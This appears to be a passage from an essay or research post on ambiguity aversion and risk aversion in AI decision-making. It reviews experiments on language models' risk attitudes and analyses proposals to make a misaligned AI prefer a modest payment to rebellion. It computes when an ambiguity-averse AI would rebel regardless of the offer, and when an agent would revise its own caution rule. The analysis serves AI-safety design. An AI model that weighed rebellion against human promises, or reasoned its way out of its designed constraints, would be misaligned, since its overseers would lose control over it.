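The result is weaker than it sounds because the two options had the same expected value, so an indifferent agent could choose the known option every time just to break the tie. In an experiment that Binmore and colleagues describe, Liu and Colman offered people a slightly larger prize for the unknown option. Doing the same with the agent would show whether it was only breaking ties or was willing to give up expected value to avoid the unknown option.

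The model's ambiguity aversion also depended on how the researchers tried to make it act sad. Describing sadness in the prompt slightly increased the aversion, while changing the model's internal activations reduced it, as human studies have found sadness does in people. Someone deploying such a model could not assume its caution would stay the same across conversations.

Newer models treat known odds differently from older ones. Mikaelson and colleagues offered OpenAI models a 50% chance of 20 tokens and measured the sure amount the models found equally good. It rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which corresponds to risk neutrality on their scale. Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 even more so, with very high rates of refusal. All these gambles had known odds, so the results don't show whether the newest models still avoid unknown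 ones.

Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse when choosing between investments. The models had to answer immediately with a single token, which may explain part of the difference, since Tak and colleagues found that reasoning moves models towards expected value. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to match chosen levels of risk aversion, which it did with high precision. Designers can evidently set a model's attitude to risk, at least in a narrow task, but the experiment didn't cover unknown probabilities.

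### Risk-averse AIs

Proposals for risk-averse AIs can sound like proposals for ambiguity aversion. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Its suggested utility for wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where a higher α means more risk aversion. (This α has nothing to do with alpha-maxmin.) The aim is to make a misaligned AI prefer a modest payment to a risky rebellion. With α = 0.01, an AI that sees a 50% chance of successful rebellion and a 51% chance that people will keep their promise cooperates for about $394, even if a successful rebellion would bring unlimited wealth.

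This AI maximizes expected utility, so it satisfies the sure-thing principle and treats an unknown probability as if it were known to equal its average. Making it ambiguity averse could help or hurt, depending on which probability is unknown. The table assumes the expected-utility AI uses the midpoint of each range.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed, expected utility | Payment needed, maxmin |
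|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 | $394 |
| 30% to 70% | 51% | $394 | $89 |
| 50% | 31% to 71% | $394 | No payment is enough |

An ambiguity-averse AI is easier to deter if it is unsure whether rebellion would work. But if it is mainly unsure whether people will keep their word, it rebels no matter what they offer. A designer who wants the benefits that Forethought describes should therefore not substitute one kind of caution for the other.

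Concave utility can sometimes imitate ambiguity aversion. Al-Najjar and Weinstein mention Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp's suggestion that people may be used to situations where one unknown affects several results at once. Suppose two hospitals use the same assistant, with equal weights on R1 and R2. If both follow policy A, their combined score is either 20 points or 0, because they are both right about the goal or both wrong. A drug that works half the time, independently in each hospital, and earns 10 points under either reward when it works has the same expected total of 10. But its total is exactly 10 half the time, so an agent with strictly concave utility over the total prefers the drug.

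If utility is the square root of the total, the drug's expected utility is 2.70 and policy A's is 2.24. With only one hospital, the two would be equally good. So even without any special attitude to unknown probabilities, a Bayesian who dislikes large total losses has a reason to be careful about a mistaken goal that many copies of an assistant share.

### Choosing a rule for its effects

Designers could give an AI an ambiguity-averse rule without believing the rule is rational. Forethought takes this view of risk aversion, noting that an AI's attitudes need not seem sensible to people. Soares also allows maxmin as a rule of thumb for humans, who are overconfident and rarely measure their options in true utilities. The same reasoning could apply to designers, who may trust a crude rule more than their own estimates of every weight and loss.

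For example, suppose the designers do put equal weights on R1 and R2, but expect the hospital to withdraw the assistant if a treatment turns out to be worthless. If withdrawal loses 3 points, policy A is worth ½ · 10 − ½ · 3 = 3.5, so C is better. The designers could reach the same choice by including this loss in the reward. A cautious rule is useful when they expect such losses but can't list them all, although it will sometimes make the assistant cautious when there aren't any.

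A capable agent might revise a rule it considers mistaken, but what it would change depends on how it judges the revision. If every weighting is admissible, a maxmin assistant that replaced itself with one that averages R1 and R2 equally would get policy A, whose worst case is 0, instead of C, which guarantees 4, so the change is bad by the assistant's own standard. The assistant does have a reason to stop its later self from reversing good plans, but locking in a plan preserves the caution that selected it. Such reflection would therefore change how the agent updates without removing its ambiguity aversion.

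An agent might instead be persuaded by an argument from outside its rule, such as the sure-thing principle. This is a more realistic concern for a language model whose caution is a trained tendency than for a planning program with a fixed formula. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility made their answers more rational across the preference questions, which included Ellsberg's. The effect was modest, but the instruction was brief and gave no arguments.

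Forethought thinks its proposed risk attitude will probably survive reflection. This is plausible, because an agent that maximizes the expectation of a concave utility function usually has no reason, by that function, to adopt a different one. Designers can also make an assistant's caution depend less on a disputed rule by giving the assistant reasons to be cautious that an expected-value maximizer would accept. For example, the plans it selects tend to be overrated, many copies of it can make the same mistake, and it may face real opponents. An agent convinced by Soares would still have to take these reasons into account.
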